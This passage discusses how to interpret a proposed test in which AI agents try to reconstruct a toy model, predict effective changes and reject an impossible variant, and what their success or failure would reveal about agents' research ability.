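If agents did no better than random search, then finding this toy model didn't take much insight once people had narrowed down the problem. That would suggest leaving more such searches to machines. If an agent predicted which changes would work, succeeded in most of its runs and recognised the impossible version, it would have shown that it can build a toy model, measure the effect and reject a false one. Because the test supplies the puzzle, success would not show that the agent can notice one itself.

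An agent might meet every criterion except the prediction about language models. It would then match its human competitors, because the repaired model also fails that criterion. An agent that made a good prediction would do better than they did, and researchers could test the prediction.

Failure would need more care to interpret, because training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the idea. When Ferreira da Silva tried a very high exponent, he got less regular codewords, but only because training had failed to find the best solution. An agent could abandon a good design after a similar training failure, and the record of its experiments would show whether it had checked for one. If the researchers also failed within a week, the task would be too hard to reveal much about agents. If the researchers succeeded but the agents repeatedly built networks with some new version of the mixed targets,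 people would have to keep checking agents' toy models.
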